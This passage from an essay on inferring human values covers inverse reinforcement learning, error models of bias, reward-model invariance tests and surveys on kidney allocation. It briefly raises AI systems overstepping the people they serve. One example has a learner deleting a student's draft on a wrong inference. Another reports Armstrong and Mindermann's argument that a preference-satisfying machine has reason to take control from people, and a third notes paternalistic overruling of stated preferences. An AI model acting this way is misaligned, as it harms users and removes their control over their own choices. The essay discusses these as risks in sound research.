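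A tool like this could reveal a bias that every rater shares, which comparing raters would miss. But the tests show only that a feature affects the scores. Before correcting the reward model, He and colleagues select the features that appear unrelated to an answer's quality. If the tool showed that a model gives higher scores to advice that defers to a user's parents, someone would still have to decide whether that was a bias or proper respect for family.

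### The designer's choice

Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". In our terms, the analyst supplies the normative premise, and the algorithm applies it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly points out that developers who try to remove cognitive biases from language models must decide which biases to remove and how.

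The choice is sometimes easy. Few people would object to training a model to give the same moral verdict whichever option comes first. For such features, these methods have an advantage over copying raters' labels because they can make a model consistent with a premise that raters accept but fail to follow.

The same methods work just as well with a premise that many people reject. A developer who thinks killing someone as a means is morally no different from killing them as a side effect could write thousands of pairs of cases that differ only in this respect, label each pair a tie, and train a reward model on them. If the training succeeded, the reward model would ignore the distinction and pass all the developer's tests of invariance. A user who asked a chatbot trained with this reward model about the trolley problem might never learn that its answer reflected the developer's position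 in an unresolved dispute.

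## Inferring what people value when their mistakes are unknown

A developer who cannot list people's mistakes in advance might hope that a learner could discover them from data. The learner would observe what people choose or condemn, and divide each response into what the person values and how she errs.

Suppose a charity can save either one named child or eight unnamed children for the same sum, and a donor asks it to save the one. She may care much more about children she can identify. Or she may value all children's lives equally, and the name and photograph misled her. If we want to help her achieve what she values, we should save the one child in the first case and the eight in the second. The replications suggest that such donors are less common than psychologists once thought, but the example makes the problem easy to see.

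In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers her reward function, a scoring of outcomes that she is trying to maximise. Most programs assume that people choose well apart from random slips:

P(action) is proportional to e^(α × value of the action)

If α is 0, the person chooses at random. The larger α is, the more reliably she picks the best action. With two options and α equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models.

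Random slips average out over many observations, but systematic mistakes do not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that allows only for random slips may predict her smoking very well and still wrongly infer that she would rather smoke than quit.

### Modelling ignorance and temptation

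An error model is a learner's set of assumptions about how people go wrong. Evans and colleagues wrote a program whose error model includes false beliefs and inconsistency over time. For the inconsistency they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward U that is d days away is worth only this much to the person now:

U / (1 + kd)

If k is 1, then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so she would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

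In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. Another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started, so her route made little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along. Discounting can explain the route. Suppose the vegetarian meal is worth 9 to her and the doughnuts 5, and she discounts by steps instead of days. At the start, the café is six steps away and worth 9/7, or 1.29, while the nearer doughnut shop is three steps away and worth 5/4, or 1.25, so she heads for the café. Three steps later, the café is worth 9/4, or 2.25, but the second doughnut shop is now one step away and worth 5/2, or 2.5.

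The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rates and random slips. When Evans and colleagues tested it on an agent who ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three, it assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A program that did not allow for discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

The program often finds several explanations for the same behaviour. For example, Beth's long route to the café doesn't by itself show why she took it. She may have been avoiding the doughnut shop because she knew she would give in. Or, if a noodle shop on her route was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

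Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. So the program explains behaviour much as people do. Nobody could check whether the explanations were true, because Alice and Beth are fictional.

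The method depends on including the right mistakes in the error model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. A program whose error model includes only hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

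Researchers now also apply joint inference to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences in repeated games together with how far ahead it plans, how often it lapses and whether it tends to repeat its moves. The researchers still had to choose which imperfections to include.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

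It would be better if a learner could find the error model for itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never reveal it. They call everything a person would do, in every situation, her policy, π. Her values are a reward function, R. A planner, p, turns values into behaviour and contains all her rationality and all her mistakes, so that

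p(R) = π

Even if the learner has the person's exact policy π, it has to infer both her reward function and her planner from π alone. Any reward function will fit, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since π already specifies everything she would do.

The table shows five ways to explain our donor.

| What she values | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
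|---|---|---|
| A named child more than eight times as much as an unnamed one | Picks what she values most | Save the named child |
| All children equally | A name and photograph distort her choice | Save the eight |
| Children's deaths, above all the named child's | Always picks what she values least | Save nobody |
| Nothing | Acts from fixed habit | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| Doing exactly what she does | Picks the most rewarding act at each moment | Leave her as she is |

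In the first two rows, some factor makes the named child count for more than eight others. We can treat that factor as part of her values or as part of her mistake without changing any prediction of what she will do.

The third row is an anti-rational agent. If we write −p for the planner that does with any reward what p does with its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so someone who always fails to get what she wants behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wishes who always succeeds.

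When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. On this measure, the third row is about as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. The last two rows are even simpler, or very nearly as simple. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than a description of π itself, and the last two rows add almost nothing to that description.

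A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how far each choice was a mistake. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, but apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest.

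A learner that preferred simple explanations might therefore conclude that people never make mistakes, either because they value nothing or because they value whatever they do. If a learner made no assumptions, then whatever policy it chose, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Nobody takes the last three rows of the table seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about one another, which they did not get from observation alone. One is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they value. This assumption rules out the anti-rational donor, but it does not help us choose between the first two rows, and philosophers have defended versions of both.

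Examining how a person reasons might help us infer what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win and think her cards are better than her opponent Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. We could tell which if we could see whether she was estimating the strength of her cards or studying Bob. But we would already have to know which processes in her brain corresponded to which thoughts. In the donor's case, we would also have to know whether her feelings about the photograph expressed her values or distorted them.

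### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much a learner can achieve with modest assumptions. They simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares contained a reward or a penalty. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and others misjudged risks. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each kind of agent planned and to infer where the rewards were. They then calculated how much reward someone would collect by acting on the network's inferences.

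Every version of the experiment assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. In one version, the network was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In another, it was given none of them but started as a copy of a perfectly rational planner, on the assumption that real agents are close to rational.

| Assumption about how the agent plans | Average share of the possible reward |
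|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The network in the last row predicted behaviour better than the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. When the agent was perfectly rational, the network predicted 72.4% of its moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. A developer who judged these learners by how well they predicted people's choices would therefore pick the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted.

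When the agent was perfectly rational, the learned planners recovered about 86% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact mathematical model of planning. But the exact model recovered only 8.7% when the agent made random slips. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners will need some knowledge of human biases as well as flexible methods.

These agents were simulated, and both aids are harder to find in ethics. Knowing the rewards in some grids corresponds to knowing what a person really values in some cases. We could perhaps assume that our donor would rather save eight unnamed children than one unnamed child. But to apply this to the choice she made, the learner would have to assume that she plans the same way when she sees a photograph, and we don't know whether she does.

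### When the error model is wrong

An agent's mistakes can help a learner infer what it values, if the learner knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't tell from its behaviour which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward. A learner that knows the agent is over-optimistic can therefore infer which reward the agent prefers.

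A learner can also identify values despite mistakes in some restricted problems. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without being sure of the facts. Suppose a judge convicts whenever she is more than 90% sure of guilt. She is treating a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, because at her threshold acquitting is nine times as likely to be a mistake as convicting. The paper gives conditions under which a learner can recover such a trade-off exactly, even from someone who decides imperfectly. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the paper assumes that the person's values consist of one trade-off between two kinds of mistake. If the judge convicts Black defendants on weaker evidence, we still have to ask whether she cares less about convicting them wrongly or overestimates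 how likely they are to be guilty.

Other researchers have asked how much harm a wrong error model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines exactly which wrong assumptions each of the usual models can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) continues this work by measuring how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones. It concludes that researchers can make models of human behaviour more accurate but never perfect.

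Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the problem but not solved it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves both an agent's goals and its beliefs about the world undetermined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which brings together methods from economics and machine learning, still describes the basic problem as ill-posed because many sets of values can produce the same behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider people who are still learning how to get what they want, so their early choices are worse than their later ones. They prove that a method can infer such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person improves, but that no method can guarantee success under others.

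Our table also leaves out the possibility that the donor had no settled view until somebody asked her. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the responses companies use to train chatbots came from people who had no settled view either. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two collections of human ratings, the majority's view of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of the prompts. If those raters had no stable opinion, a learner that tried to separate their values from their errors would have no values to find. But someone can hold a real conviction and apply it inconsistently, so removing inconsistent raters may also remove some real values.

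### Predicting what people would judge under better conditions

A learner could begin with mistakes that people already recognise, instead of discovering every mistake from behaviour. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a system that predicts what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

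The idea resembles the full-information theories of Brandt and Railton, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to estimate the effects of particular errors with surveys and experiments. They take their model from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

First, the researchers ask people which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In preliminary surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should matter, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants. The researchers then ask people to choose between patients who differ in the relevant features, and train a model to predict each person's choices.

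The corrections use all three kinds of diagnosis:

- To remove the influence of irrelevant features, the researchers leave race and similar details out of the descriptions. Postcodes and other details may still reveal a patient's race, so they also check whether otherwise similar Black and White patients have the same chance of a kidney.
- To correct for ignorance, they give some participants more information than others and measure how the judgments change. The model can then predict what the less informed participants would have said.
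- To correct for inconsistency, they study how wording and order affect people's answers, and predict what someone would say after seeing both versions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also want to correct for confusion. If a participant gives a feature great weight when each patient's description lists nine features, but little weight when it lists three, the longer description may have confused her. They admit that confusion might be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to the context. For instance, a violent crime might matter more once we learn that the victim was the patient's child.

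### What researchers have built

Researchers have made more progress in predicting people's judgments than in correcting them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is about kidney exchanges between patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. A husband who cannot donate to his wife might donate to a stranger, whose sister then donates to the wife. Computers find the combination of exchanges that gives the most people a transplant, but sometimes several combinations do this equally well.

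To break these ties, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which features a policy should take into account. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the survey had used age as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in every possible pair. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of his comparisons, and a 70-year-old with the same health and habits won 56%. The researchers used these answers to calculate a weight for each kind of patient.

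Freedman and colleagues tested the weights only in simulations, as a proof of concept. Using the weights changed the chances of being matched for some patients with hard-to-match blood types, but the order in which the weights ranked patients mattered more than the exact size of the weights. They left out features that people considered unacceptable, such as race, but did not try to correct the judgments for ignorance or confusion.

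Later work has shown that people's judgments are hard to model even before any mistakes are corrected. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their decisions. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple set of weights cannot represent, such as counting a patient's age only above a certain point. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that represent such rules and predict choices accurately, but these models were built from the answers of only 15 people in one study and 40 in another.

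A developer cannot learn what people value simply by asking a chatbot. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models' choices with people's and found systematic differences when several moral considerations conflicted.

Slides from the National Academies describe a less ambitious version of the plan, which its developers have been applying to kidney allocation. A person trains a model of her own moral views when she is calm and has time to think, inspects it, and corrects whatever she disagrees with. The model can later warn her about decisions that don't fit those views. Giubilini and Savulescu's *The artificial moral advisor* proposes a similar adviser that would be impartial and consistent but would work from the user's own principles. Both plans let the user decide what counts as a mistake.

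### Can people identify their own mistakes?

Suppose our donor says afterwards that she should have saved the eight. Her remark is another piece of behaviour the learner has to explain. She may be reporting what she values, or she may only want to sound fair.

The learner could still treat the remark as evidence. Suppose it first thinks the first two explanations in the table are equally likely. It expects her to say this 80% of the time if the photograph misled her, and 30% of the time if it did not. Her remark then raises the probability that it misled her from 50% to 73%. But the 80% and 30% figures are part of an error model, and the learner cannot get them from her behaviour alone.

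Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to question people's accounts of their own errors. People tend to overlook their own biases. The order of survey questions can change how they describe their values. In one experiment on gambling choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. So people's judgments about their own errors are open to some of the same influences as the judgments they are supposed to correct.

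We might get better evidence by showing the donor a proposed correction and asking whether she accepts it, since she could object if the learner had misunderstood her. However, people may accept a correction because of who proposes it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions, then showed them what looked like an AI's assessment of their moral views. The assessments were random, but participants who read that they would care more about life expectancy later favoured patients with longer life expectancies. A learner that asked people to confirm its corrections might therefore create the values it then attributes to them.

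If the donor rejects the correction, the learner has to decide whether to believe her. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that reward models improve when a language model looks for biased feedback and the training adjusts for it, even if some of the bias is missed. The paper also acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a machine overrules people's stated preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to take control away from them if it models them as bad at satisfying those preferences themselves.

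A short list of features that nearly everyone considers irrelevant would give the learner a firmer starting point. If being named is on the list, the learner can reject the explanation that the donor values named children more. The learner also needs a few other assumptions, such as that people care about what happens to others, usually do better than chance at getting what they value, and make similar mistakes in similar cases. We needed a similar assumption about chance to rank the three judges.

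With these assumptions, a learner could probably correct for the influence of race on decisions about kidneys. It could not infer from them whether the influence of a criminal record or the number of dependants is a mistake, because people disagree about whether those features matter. It also could not always infer which way to correct a judgment, as we saw with the donations to Rokia.

The list itself comes from human judgment, so Rini could ask what justifies it. It has two advantages over the verdicts it corrects. People can consider in general whether names should matter without looking at a photograph of a child, and those who disagree about particular cases often agree about which features are irrelevant. But a learner should not always trust general judgments over particular ones. For example, the general rule against lying needed correcting in the case of the grandmother who lied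 to the soldiers.

### What people value and what is right

A model can predict people's choices well without capturing the values behind them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences between outcomes, but not the values that produced them. For example, people who would give a kidney to a 30-year-old man rather than a 70-year-old may think that the younger man will live longer, or that the older one has already had a fair share of life. If a new treatment gave both patients another 20 years, only the second reason would still favour the younger man. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg plan to separate such reasons by varying age and life expectancy independently.

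Even if we knew exactly what people value, we could still ask whether they are right to value it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about human behaviour as instructions for how a machine ought to behave. The same objection applies to predictions of what people would judge on reflection. Most participants in the kidney surveys thought that past alcohol abuse should be given some weight in deciding who gets a kidney. Suppose they would still think so after learning everything about the causes of addiction. That fact about them would not settle whether a hospital should treat former drinkers less favourably.

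Some philosophers would say that wrongness just is the disapproval of ideal observers, so there is no further question of whether those observers are right. They would then have to explain what to do when informed and impartial people disagree. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not commit themselves to this view. They treat the judgments of idealised people as evidence of what is right, and accept that this evidence may be misleading. How good the evidence is depends on whether ignorance, confusion and recognised biases are the main sources of moral error. If calm and well-informed people share a prejudice that none of them recognises as one, a model that accurately predicts their judgments will reproduce the prejudice.

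The system could still help the surgeon at 3 a.m. If it predicts that he would choose a different patient when rested and fully informed, he has a reason to reconsider or call a colleague. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the final decision to him.
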